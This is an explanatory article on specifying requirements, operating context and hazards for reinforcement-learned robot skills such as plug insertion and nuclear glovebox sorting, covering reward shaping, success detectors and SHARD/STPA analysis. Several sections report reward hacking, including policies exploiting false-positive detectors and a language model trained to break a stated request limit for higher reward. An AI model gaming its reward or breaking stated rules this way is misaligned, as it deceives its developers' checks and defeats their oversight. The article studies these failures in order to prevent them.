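# Specifying what a robot skill must do, and where it is safe, before reinforcement learning

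## How a robot learns by trial and error, and what must be decided first

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a machine learns a behaviour by trying actions and receiving a score for the result. Roboticists use it mostly for skills that are hard to program by hand, such as meshing a gear, routing a cable or pushing a plug into a socket. A skill here is a behaviour with a start condition, a goal and an end. The robot learns a policy, which is a rule (in practice a neural network) that turns what it senses into its next action.

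Developers shape a learned policy by choosing the score, the starting positions, the sensors and the permitted movements, and they must make most of these choices before the first trial. They don't write the policy line by line, and they can't read the trained network to work out what it will do near the socket, as they could with a hand-written controller.

### The learning loop

Plug insertion is a small enough skill to show every part of the process. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, to insert a plug. The gripper starts about 15 cm from its target, already holding the plug.

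At each step, the policy receives an observation, which consists of images from two wrist cameras, the arm's pose and velocity, the forces and torques on it, and the state of the gripper. The policy then outputs an action, a small shift and turn of the gripper on a scale of 1 cm and 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees). The arm moves, and the learner receives a reward, a number that in this case depends only on whether the plug is fully in. An episode is one attempt, which ends on success or after 300 steps. Then the plug comes out, the arm goes back, and the next episode begins.

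The mathematical form of this loop is a Markov decision process, written (S, A, ρ, P, r, γ). "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for training real robot arms, define the symbols for a robot, and for the plug they come to this:

- S, the state space, holds every observation the policy can receive: the camera images plus the arm's readings.
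- A, the action space, holds every command the policy can give: all the small shifts and turns.
- ρ, the initial-state distribution, fixes where episodes begin. Liu and colleagues mostly used one fixed start; in a robustness test they moved the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm in each horizontal direction.
- P, the transition probabilities, gives the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Friction and the give in the gripper are in here. Nobody knows P for a real socket, and the robot only ever samples it.
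- r, the reward function, gives 1 for a fully inserted plug and 0 otherwise.
- γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. Its value for the plug was 0.97.

The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. With a yes/no reward, this amounts to maximising the probability of success, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, except that a discount factor γ below 1 also makes earlier successes worth more. Liu and colleagues gave the learner a deliberately poor demonstration of 99 steps, and the first policy to succeed in all 50 tests needed only 54. At γ = 0.97, a success after 54 steps is worth about 0.2 and one after 99 steps about 0.05. The discount factor therefore favours the faster success by about four to one, even though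 no one specified speed in the reward.

When a reward arrives only at the end, the learner has to trace it back to the moves that led to it. Systems like SERL therefore train a second network to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. Over many updates, the value of a seated plug spreads backwards to the final push, then to the alignment before it, then to the approach. The policy shifts towards actions with high values. To find better actions, it also has to try some that look worse. This exploration is usually done by drawing each action from a bell curve around the policy's current best guess.

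### Why exploration is dangerous and slow on a real arm

Random actions do little harm in free space, but when a robot is holding a part against a socket, they push the part in random directions with random force. In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) spent two years on 22 real insertion tasks with connectors, keys and plugs. Standard learning algorithms with the least built-in knowledge of contact succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, and unstructured learning repeatedly destroyed real components. Voigt and Haddadin attribute this to forces that were neither precise nor directed enough for the task. Given a known goal position, their own method, which builds in compliant control and the phases of an insertion, succeeded on all 22 tasks after less than an hour of training on each.

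The controller underneath the policy matters for the same reason. If it is too stiff, it can bend the pins of a circuit board, and if it is too soft, it has difficulty moving the part into place quickly. In *SERL*, Luo and colleagues require the controller to be safe enough for the learner to act at random. Damage can also be gradual. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot platform for reinforcement learning research, reports that the robot wore holes in its feet while learning.

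Training is slow because one arm gathers only one second of experience per second, someone or something has to pull the plug out after each success, and random motion almost never seats a plug. After eight minutes of training from 20 demonstrations, SERL inserted the plug in 0 of 50 tests. Liu and colleagues reached 50 of 50 in the same time by adding automatic corrections from a single demonstration. Luo, Xu and colleagues needed 1 to 2.5 hours for a range of harder tasks, with a person ready to take over. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured a human intervention rate of 52% when they trained USB insertion with the same system, against about 1% with their own automated alternative.

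### Simulation, hardware or both

Simulation avoids most of these problems. *DexSim2Real* (2026) describes training in 4,096 simulated environments at once on four graphics processors, with peg insertion among the tasks. Even if each environment ran only in real time, an hour would yield about 170 days of practice, and a pin that snaps in simulation doesn't need to be replaced.

The simulator's P differs from the real robot's. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates this mismatch into camera images, force readings and the physics of contact. One comparison policy had exact part positions in simulation and succeeded 96.4% of the time. On the real arm, where it used camera estimates of those positions, it succeeded 77.5% of the time. The paper's own policy, which never relied on exact positions,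 fell only from 96.0% to 93.3%.

A good simulated score can also hide how much a design choice matters on the real robot. The robot in *SimRetract* (2026) takes a retractor, the tool that holds a surgical wound open, from a surgeon's hand. Removing the mask that marks the instrument in the camera image lowered grasp success by 6 percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the real robot.

Voigt and Haddadin go further and argue that simulation cannot replace real contact, because simulators treat parts as rigid and miss deformation and variable friction. That claim looks too strong for plugs. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained one policy entirely in simulation, on a hexagonal peg, then used it to insert real USB connectors, two-pin and three-pin plugs and other parts it had not been trained on. It succeeded in 152 of 160 trials across eight tasks. The policy used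 fingertip sensors to detect contact, and a person had calibrated the hole's position by hand. Its success rate is still some way short of the perfect record that Voigt and Haddadin report, so the dispute is now more about whether simulation can close that gap than about whether it works at all.

Many developers start training in simulation, which is cheaper, and finish on the real robot, where a badly specified learner can break things. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, an undated set of slides, Puze Liu reports that a robot playing air hockey had a success rate of 86% in simulation, 12% when first transferred to the real table, and 71% after 3,000 real episodes, which took about 24 hours. A second robot arm reset the game between attempts.

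### Three things to write down

Of the six symbols, the developer chooses S, A, ρ, r and γ, while P belongs to the socket or the simulator. None of them has a natural place for "this must never happen". A developer needs three kinds of statement, and for the plug a first version might run as follows (the 49 and the 10 are only illustrations):

- Functional requirement, what the skill must achieve: from 15 cm away, the robot seats the plug fully within 300 steps in at least 49 of 50 attempts.
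- Safety requirement, what must not happen, or how rarely it may: the plug never presses on the socket with more than 10 newtons.
- Operating context, the conditions in which the skill may be used: a two-pin plug already in the gripper, a socket fixed to the bench, a starting position within 3 cm of the usual one, cameras in their original mounts, nobody within reach of the arm.

An arm can meet the safety requirement without meeting the functional one, by never moving, or meet the functional requirement unsafely, by ramming the plug in every time. The operating context sets conditions on the surroundings, and the two requirements apply only when those conditions hold. The same concern can belong to the context or to the safety requirement, depending on how it is handled. "Nobody within reach" is part of the context if a fence keeps people out. If the robot itself has to notice a person and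 stop, it becomes a safety requirement, and the developer has to train or build something to meet it.

The order matters as well. The University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, a page of safety guidance, sets the learned component the task of meeting safety requirements that engineers have already defined and allocated to it. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, apply the same order to reinforcement learning and allow for going back when a requirement turns out to be wrong or out of reach. Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, keep out of unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. A separate team then tested the trained policy from random starts and again from starts close to the obstacle:

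| Requirement | Random starts (500 trials) | Starts 0.2–0.3 m from the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left, at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| At most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

From the near starts, the policy meets the collision limit but not the other two requirements. Imrie and colleagues list all three as safety requirements, although reaching the goal is a functional requirement. Even the results in the first column are weaker than they look. An average of 15.51 steps does not rule out individual missions longer than 20 steps, and with 500 trials the sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so 60.8% is weak support for a claim of 60%.

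A change of context can also make a skill fail. When Wang and colleagues moved a camera sideways by 2 cm in a gear-meshing task, the success rate of the policy that depended on estimated part positions dropped from 90% to 10%. If the specification includes "cameras in their original mounts", the skill was used outside its operating context; otherwise, it failed its functional requirement.

### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

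"Safe reinforcement learning" can mean that the robot stays safe during training or that the trained policy is safe. Puze Liu distinguishes the two using a function k that is positive when the robot breaks a limit, for instance the contact force minus 10 newtons. Safe exploration requires k(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ≤ 0 at every step t throughout training, where π is the policy. Safe policy learning allows violations during training and requires only that the finished policy satisfy E[Σₜ γᵗ k(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ η, which caps the expected discounted total of k at η. Safe exploration takes more preparation because the developer must know the limits and how the robot moves, or have a backup policy ready.

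*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses safety during training, with USB insertion as its real-world test. A separate network checks each action before the arm carries it out. If the predicted risk is too high, or the network has too little evidence to judge, a recovery policy steers the arm away. This reduced unsafe events by 13.4 to 57.1% relative to earlier recovery methods, but *SEVI* does not guarantee that none will occur. These interventions shift the training data towards gentler moves, but the task reward is unchanged and does not penalise a hard push, so a developer who later removes the checking network has little reason to expect a gentle policy. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which covers a related method tested only in simulation, states explicitly that the method changes the safety of training but not the capabilities of the deployed policy.

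The opposite case is common in simulation. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark whose simulator tracks damage to objects, the learner loses reward in proportion to the damage it causes. Training from scratch with this penalty gave over 80% safe task completion, against almost 0% in the comparison case. The policy learned to be careful by damaging simulated objects, so the same training on a real bench would have caused real damage. The plug's specification therefore needs to state whether the 10-newton limit applies during training, use, or both.

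### Where the specification enters training

A developer can put these statements into training in five places. The reward function can give points for a seated plug, though a carelessly designed one will reinforce some other behavior. A constraint, separate from the reward, can limit hard presses. The training setup can measure force and pull the plug out between episodes. Limits on states and actions can rule out some movements altogether, as when Liu and colleagues kept the gripper within 3 cm of its starting point in each horizontal direction. Demonstrations can show the learner an approach that already works.

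## Stating what the skill must achieve

The plug's first functional requirement was that the robot seat the plug fully in at least 49 of 50 attempts. Two engineers could watch the same 50 attempts and disagree about whether the robot had passed, because the requirement doesn't specify how far off-centre the plug may start, what "fully" means or who checks.

### A complete functional requirement

To settle such disputes, a requirement must specify the start states, success condition, time limit, required success rate and measurement method.

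Start states matter because a very small shift can decide whether the skill succeeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (Schoettler, Nair et al., 2019) trained a robot arm to insert three kinds of connector and tested each policy 25 times. One policy inserted a multi-pin connector every time when the robot had the exact socket position, but only 60% of the time when that position was off by 1 mm.

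The success condition needs the same care. In HIL-SERL, the human-in-the-loop system from the previous section, Luo and colleagues counted a memory card as inserted if it was fully in its slot but had not triggered the lock, which made it easy to pull out for the next attempt. That condition suits training but not a finished computer. After the robot had assembled the whole motherboard, they also checked that the computer booted.

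The success rate covers all future attempts from the stated starts, but a test samples only some of them. If the robot succeeds in 49 of 50 independent attempts, its observed rate is 98%, but its true rate can only be said to be at least 90.9% with 95% confidence. If all 50 succeed, that lower bound rises to 94.2%. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, a developer needs 59 attempts without a failure or 93 with at most one, and must choose between the two before testing starts.

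The plug's requirement now reads as follows (the numbers are again illustrations):

- Start: the plug is in the gripper, 15 cm from the socket, with a random horizontal offset of up to 3 cm in each direction.
- Success: the gap between plug and socket is under 0.5 mm and the circuit is closed, and both stay true for one second after the gripper lets go.
- Time limit: 300 steps, or 30 seconds at ten steps per second.
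- Rate: at least 95% of attempts, shown with 95% confidence.
- Measurement: 93 attempts with a fixed policy and no exploration, on unworn sockets, with at most one failure. A person checks the gap with a gauge that played no part in training.

The sockets have to be unworn because wear makes insertion easier. Schoettler and colleagues replaced their USB adapter periodically for this reason.

The last item separates testing from training. Park's (2025) master's thesis, *Towards Scalable Robot Learning without Physical Robots*, formalizes this separation. The developer may change the training environment's rewards, observations and starting states as much as learning requires, but evaluates the policy in a test environment that keeps the original task.

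### Sparse, shaped and ordered rewards

The learner needs a reward, so it can't use that list directly. The simplest is the plug's yes/no reward from the previous section (r = 1 on success, 0 otherwise), which roboticists call a sparse reward. For a USB plug, Schoettler and colleagues used the electrical connection as the success signal and called it "the exact true reward for the task of connecting a cable". That signal is slightly less exact for the requirement above, because the contacts can meet before the plug is fully in.

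Sparse rewards are easy to write but can be very hard to learn from. When Park replaced the hand-designed reward in a simulated robot-hand task with a sparse one, the trained policy's score fell from 38,777 to 0. A simulated humanoid's score fell less, from 7,554 to 5,237.

Developers therefore often add reward for progress, which is known as shaping. Schoettler and colleagues also tried a reward based on the distance d to the goal and the vertical force f. Leaving out a third term that matters only in the last centimetre, it was

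r = −100·d − 0.1·f.

If d is in metres, being 1 mm further away lowers the reward as much as pressing with one more newton. The learner acts on this trade-off, though no one would write it into a requirement. After insertion, the force term changed sign, so pressing harder increased the reward. This improved learning, but it would also reward a policy for exceeding the plug's 10-newton limit.

Shaping can change which policy is best. Suppose the developer adds a reward of 0.1 for every step that the plug spends within 1 cm of the socket, and success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.97, a policy that hovers near the socket collects a discounted total of about 3.3 from the moment it arrives. A policy that inserts the plug ten steps after arriving collects about 1.6, so the best policy never inserts it.

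Potential-based shaping avoids this. The developer picks a function Φ that scores each state, such as minus the distance to the socket, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). That depends only on where the plug started, so all policies get the same bonus and their ranking doesn't change. (An episode that runs out of time leaves a remainder, but after 300 steps the factor γᵀ is about 0.0001.) Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in 1999. It protects the best policy under the original reward, including any mistakes in that reward, and it doesn't guarantee that the learner will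 find that policy.

Some skills also have steps that must happen in order. The robot has to align the plug, seat it and then let go, and letting go early drops it. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements about time. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, describe how a program can turn a statement into a margin, which is positive if the robot satisfied it and negative if not. For "the gap g falls below 0.5 mm within 300 steps", the margin is

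ρ = max over t ≤ 300 of (0.5 − gₜ).

An attempt that closes the gap to 0.2 mm scores +0.3, and one that stops at 2 mm scores −1.5.

An automaton can handle the order. It is a small diagram of stages, here u = 0 (approaching), 1 (aligned), 2 (seated) and 3 (released with the plug still in), and the reward is

rₜ = 1 if u advances at step t, and 0 otherwise.

The automaton moves forward only when the next event in the order occurs. It never moves back, so the robot can't collect reward repeatedly by seating and unseating the plug. The policy also has to observe u, because otherwise the reward would depend on a history that the policy can't observe. Both methods need measurements of the gap and the alignment, which a simulator has exactly but a real robot has to estimate.

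### A learned success detector and its errors

Many real tasks have no electrical signal that indicates success, so developers train a network to recognise it in camera images. For HIL-SERL, a person drives the robot through the task and presses a button when it succeeds, which labels the images. Collecting about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images takes around five minutes. A small network on top of a pretrained image model then learns to output 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues report accuracy generally above 95%. It was 96% for picking up and inserting a USB connector, using one side camera.

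Accuracy is the wrong measure to rely on here because five-sixths of the images are negative, so a detector that always output 0 would be 83% accurate. If the evaluation images have the same mix, a detector with 96% accuracy could have a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to 4.8%. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting false positives and false negatives separately, with the number of labels each is based on.

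False positives matter most because the detector checks every frame, and a single positive ends the episode with a reward. If the false-positive rate is p, the chance of at least one false success in n independent frames is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 300 frames, that chance is 99.8% when p is 2% and still 26% when p is 0.1%. Bringing it below 1% requires a false-positive rate of at most about one in 30,000 frames, and confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 90,000 independent negative images with no errors.

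Real frames are not independent, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same. If errors come in blocks of ten frames, 300 frames behave like 30, and the 99.8% falls to about 45%. But such blocks also mean that the errors are tied to particular situations. Perhaps the plug rests at an angle that hides the gap from the side camera, and the detector is wrong every time. Requiring five positive frames in a row would remove almost all isolated errors, but not this one.

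Training then makes false successes more common. The learner receives the same reward for a false success as for a real one, so it raises the value of the moves that led to it, and the policy repeats them. This is reward hacking, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task. One of its examples is a robot that triggers a sensor without completing the job.

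*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of evidence from language models, concludes that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive if it can reach whatever triggers the error. In one experiment it covers, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the false positives were empty answers. For robots, Wan and colleagues infer that a low average error is enough for a detector that sorts recorded data, but a detector that supplies a training reward needs to have "no exploitable region".

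HIL-SERL's policies nevertheless succeeded in all their final tests, so training can succeed with an imperfect detector. HIL-SERL's developers collected extra examples of false positives where needed, and a person watched the robot and could take over. Unattended training lacks both protections unless its developer builds replacements.

### Reward hacking on a physical robot

A detector can also be wrong about which task the robot completed. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack* (a different group from HIL-SERL's) studied a robot that had to open the middle one of several drawers. They trained policies in simulation, using a reward from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores robot videos against an instruction. For comparison, they trained others on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further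 training, with 120 trials per condition:

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement in the second row. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the 14-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the simulator's record is wide, at about 4 to 25 points. Larger tests in simulation showed the same pattern.

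Robometer also looked accurate on the usual measure. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. However, most failures in the test set were attempts that achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure dropped to 54%, close to chance.

Wrong-drawer failures became more common because they earned more reward than the average attempt. If training maximises reward while keeping the policy close to its starting point π₀, the best policy gives each possible attempt τ a probability proportional to π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β), where a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀. While the policy stays close, a type of outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the average of all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so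 training made both more common and feeble attempts less common.

The developer can therefore check the reward before training by running the starting policy, labeling the outcomes, scoring them with the proposed reward, and looking for any kind of failure that scores above the attempts it could replace. This check predicted the direction correctly in all nine studies in *CriticHack*, although the researchers made two of the predictions only after training. They also found a repair, shown in the last row of the table. Before scoring an attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place and renders the images again, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward.

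### Why a reward is not a requirement

In the drawer case, the reward measured the task badly. A reward can also measure useful work correctly and still teach a policy to break a rule. Shen (2026) studied this in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* with a small language model (4 billion parameters) in text-based office and software workflows, without robots.

In one workflow, the model completes computing jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit during both training and testing, but the software doesn't enforce it. Shen built the tasks so that the model can always reach the goal within the limit, while some way of exceeding it earns more than any permitted approach. One copy of the model trained on the task reward alone. Another lost 1 point if it had broken a rule at any time during the attempt. The results for 48 attempts per model were:

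| Outcome under the limit | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule and gained from it | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Broke any rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of possible work done | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

All three versions reached the minimum goal in every attempt, and the one that broke the most rules did the most real work. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, profitable violations reached 97.9% after 128 updates. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break rules only partly removed the habit.

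Shen created the conflict deliberately, so these rates don't predict how often it will occur elsewhere, and a plug policy may behave very differently from a language model. But the same reasoning applies to both. Training reinforced violations even though the learner was told the rule, because the reward ignored it. A typical insertion policy receives images and forces, and isn't even told the rules.

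### Rewards written by language models

Writing reward functions by hand is slow and error-prone, so developers have tried using language models instead. The best-known system is Eureka. As Wan and colleagues describe it, a language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each, ranks the candidates by the task's own success measure, and asks the model to improve on the best. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments but needed many full training runs. That many runs are feasible in simulation, but doing them on a single real arm seems impractical.

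Park tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot using GPT-4. The reward GPT-4 wrote scored 0.986, compared with 0.973 for the human design. When GPT-4 had to design the reward and the robot's observations together, the score fell to 0.196, and when it also had to design the actions, it failed to produce working code. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. According to *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), another weakness is that rewards written for a whole task tend to be very complex and often need human feedback or extensive search. The paper proposes splitting the task into short subtasks instead.

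Eureka's ranking step works only because someone has already defined success and how to measure it. A stronger model would not change this. Without that definition, a developer can confirm that the generated code runs, but not that it rewards the right thing. Automating reward design therefore makes the functional requirement more important, since it may be the only part a person has written.

### Could a good enough reward replace the requirement?

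Some researchers would say that all of these failures come from bad rewards. The idea has a respectable pedigree in Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. The experiments above offer it some support. The drawer policies trained on the simulator's record improved with hardly any increase in wrong-drawer failures, and Shen's penalty eliminated profitable rule-breaking. Shen also gives the condition under which such a penalty should work. If the best rule-breaking attempt earns V_s and the best permitted one earns V_c, a penalty λ makes the permitted attempt the better choice whenever

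λ > V_s − V_c.

But to apply this formula, a developer must first define a violation, find a way to detect it, and estimate how much reward the robot could gain from it. Defining and detecting violations is most of the work of writing a requirement.

Maximizing an accurate reward can also produce a policy that fails the requirement. With the plug's sparse reward, γ = 0.97 and a detector that never makes a mistake, a careful policy that always succeeds after 60 steps has an expected discounted return of about 0.16. A hasty policy that succeeds after 50 steps, but only 90% of the time, has a return of about 0.20. Maximizing the return therefore favors the hasty policy, which misses the 95% requirement, even though both policies are well within the time limit. Setting γ closer to 1 would fix this example, but the developer would only know to do so by comparing the policy's success rate with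 the required rate.

Finally, a reward describes the goal of training, but training may not reach it. Shen's penalised model still broke a rule in 8.3% of attempts, apparently without any benefit. Better rewards should make such failures rarer, but measuring how rare they are requires a separate test against a written requirement.

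## Finding the hazards of a skill that does not exist yet

The plug's only safety requirement so far is that it never presses on the socket with more than 10 newtons. That requirement came from a guess about what could go wrong. Finding the other hazards requires a method that works before training, when there is no policy to observe.

Engineers face the same problem with chemical plants and aircraft, which they have to make safe before building them. They use hazard analysis, in which a team searches a description of the design for ways it could lead to harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that, in some worst-case surroundings, will lead to a loss such as an injury. For example, a live plug left half out of its socket with its pins exposed is a hazard. The loss is a shock to someone who touches the pins, and a possible cause of the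 hazard is a worn gripper that let go too soon. The developer can control whether the plug stays half out, but not who walks past the bench later.

### Failing functions and guide words

Functional failure analysis is the simplest of the methods, and aerospace engineers use it widely. As *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) describes it, the analyst lists the system's functions and considers three ways each could fail: it doesn't happen, it happens when it isn't needed, or it happens incorrectly. For each failure, the analyst works out the effects and records any change the design needs.

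Pumfrey's example is a car's speed sensor, which feeds both the engine and the automatic gearbox. An inaccurate reading has no significant safety effect at the engine, but at the gearbox it can cause unwanted gear shifts. The same fault therefore gets two entries with different safety assessments.

"It happens wrongly" covers a lot, so other methods break it down. The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the mid-1960s. A team of about six people goes through a plant's pipes one by one and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to the pressure, temperature and flow in each. Combining "more" with "pressure" gives the deviation "more pressure", and the team looks for its causes and consequences. The team then either agrees on a change or records why the design is acceptable without one.

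Pumfrey adapted HAZOP to computer systems under the name SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Analysts follow flows of information instead of fluids, and use different guide words. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, redefined these for a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays:

- Omission: the robot doesn't act when it should.
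- Commission: it acts without a valid trigger.
- Early or late: it acts at the wrong time, by the clock or relative to another event.
- Value: the data, movement or force is wrong.

Pumfrey also divided wrong values into coarse ones, which the system can detect, and subtle ones, which it can't. A speed reading of 900 km/h in a car is coarse, while a reading of 60 when the car is doing 50 is subtle unless the car has another measurement to compare it with.

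The work can be slow. In one of Pumfrey's trials, five people spent two days on an aircraft subsystem and finished only seven information flows, partly because the design drawings were confusing. They did confirm a suspected hazard that was missing from the system's existing hazard analysis.

### The AID project

Researchers at the University of York applied these methods to a robot arm that learns by reinforcement learning. Their project, AID (Assuring the safe use of AI-enabled autonomy in nuclear Decommissioning), concerned old gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which nuclear workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The arm would identify, pick up and move the objects inside so people could stay further away. The team worked with a mock glovebox and a simulated copy of it.

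The University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) describes the order of the analysis. The team began with a functional failure analysis of the arm's learned functions, recording failure conditions, the operating modes in which they could occur, their effects and their severity. It then applied a guide-word study to the learned component and used the results to specify its safety requirements. Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) identify the guide-word study as SHARD in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*.

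The result was a set of top-level safety requirements. The arm must classify objects correctly, put them in the right place, handle them safely, and complete its tasks reliably. It must also preserve the integrity of the glovebox and the arrangement of things inside it. The team linked each requirement to one or more severity classes.

An analysis of a similar robotic glovebox gives a sense of how severe the harm could be. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) identified the possible harms to people as cuts, indirect exposure to radiation, and direct exposure if the whole system failed.

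The following rows illustrate how an analyst gets from a failure to a requirement for an arm like AID's. They are worked examples, not entries from the project. The functional failure analysis comes first:

| Function | Failure condition | Operating mode | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry an object to its container | The arm moves faster than intended | Autonomous sorting | The arm or the object hits the glovebox wall | High, because a crack could release contamination |

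The guide-word study then looks at the information behind that movement, which is the velocity command that the policy sends to each joint:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guide word | Value (subtle) |
| Deviation | A joint velocity is higher than intended but plausible |
| Possible causes | The cameras place the object further away than it is; the simulator used lighter objects; the reward favours finishing quickly |
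| Effects | The arm drops the object or strikes the wall |
| Detection and protection | None: the velocity is within the arm's normal range, so a range check passes it |
| Recommendations | 1. Set a lower speed limit near the walls, outside the policy. 2. Calculate a reference speed separately from the distance left to travel, and stop the arm if the command exceeds it by a set margin. 3. Test with heavy objects and deliberately wrong camera estimates, recording the peak speed. |

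Both rows lead to the requirement to preserve the glovebox's integrity. The first two recommendations help the system detect a subtle error by giving it something to compare the command with. The reference speed needs its own distance measurement, though, or a camera error will make both calculations wrong. The third cause is easy to overlook because nothing has broken. As the plug example showed, a discount factor alone can make a faster policy score higher.

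### What the AID analysis took for granted

Imrie and Stefanakos list the assumptions behind the analysis:

- Objects are free of one another before the arm handles them.
- The system doesn't depend on a person to correct it.
- It doesn't depend on sensors outside its own boundary.
- The autonomous system carries every safety responsibility.

If objects arrive tangled, the arm can pick up the right one and drag another along. It would then classify and place the first object correctly, but it would also disturb the arrangement of the box and carry more weight in the gripper than the analysts had allowed for.

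If the system relies on a person, that person can respond late or misunderstand what the robot is doing, and the analysis has no entries for those errors. Such errors may be common. Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards in the breast X-ray procedure came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states, even though no component had failed. An outside sensor would also add its own delays and faults.

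The last assumption is cautious, since the analysts can't count on a safeguard that someone else provides. But if another team runs the ventilation that keeps contamination inside the box, the arm alone can't guarantee containment. The two teams then need to agree on who is responsible for what.

A developer can make an assumption part of the operating context and check it during use, for instance by having the arm lift each object slightly and weigh it before carrying it away. Otherwise the analysts have to drop the assumption and redo the affected rows. They also have to redo affected rows if the design changes. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that a SHARD analysis can lose much of its value when the finished system differs from the design the team examined.

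### Hazards of inserting a plug

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses and works back to the commands that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a problem of control, because parts that all work as designed can still combine to cause an accident. For the plug, the steps run as follows:

1. Name the losses: injury to a person, and damage to the plug, socket or arm.
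2. Name the hazards: the plug presses on the socket harder than the parts can bear, or it sits partly inserted with live pins exposed.
3. Turn each hazard into a constraint on the whole system: contact force stays within what the parts can bear, and exposed pins are never live.
4. Draw the control structure. An operator starts and stops the policy, the policy commands the motion controller, and the controller moves the arm. Forces, positions and images travel back up.
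5. Look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
6. Turn each unsafe action into a constraint on the controller, and look for scenarios that could bring it about, such as a force sensor that reads low.

The *STPA Handbook* calls the four categories in step 5 "provably complete". That covers the kinds of error, but the analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each one matters. SHARD's guide words prompt much the same search:

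| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The arm doesn't back off when the plug jams | Force rises until something bends |
| Commission | The arm keeps pushing after the plug is in | The socket takes needless strain |
| Early | The gripper lets go when the plug is half in | Live pins may be exposed |
| Late | The arm reacts to a jam after a delay | The force overshoots its limit |
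| Value | A sideways movement is too large but plausible | The pins take a load from the side |

The hazard in the commission row could arise in practice, since the reward that Schoettler and colleagues used for connectors increased when the robot pressed harder after insertion. The original 10-newton limit doesn't address the hazard in the early row.

These rows need numbers before anyone can test them. The mammography robot's initial functional requirements include a response time under one second and a posture accuracy of 5 mm, but its initial safety requirements call for "gentle, smooth movement" and contain no figures. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) where a limit is still unknown, so that the gap stays visible.

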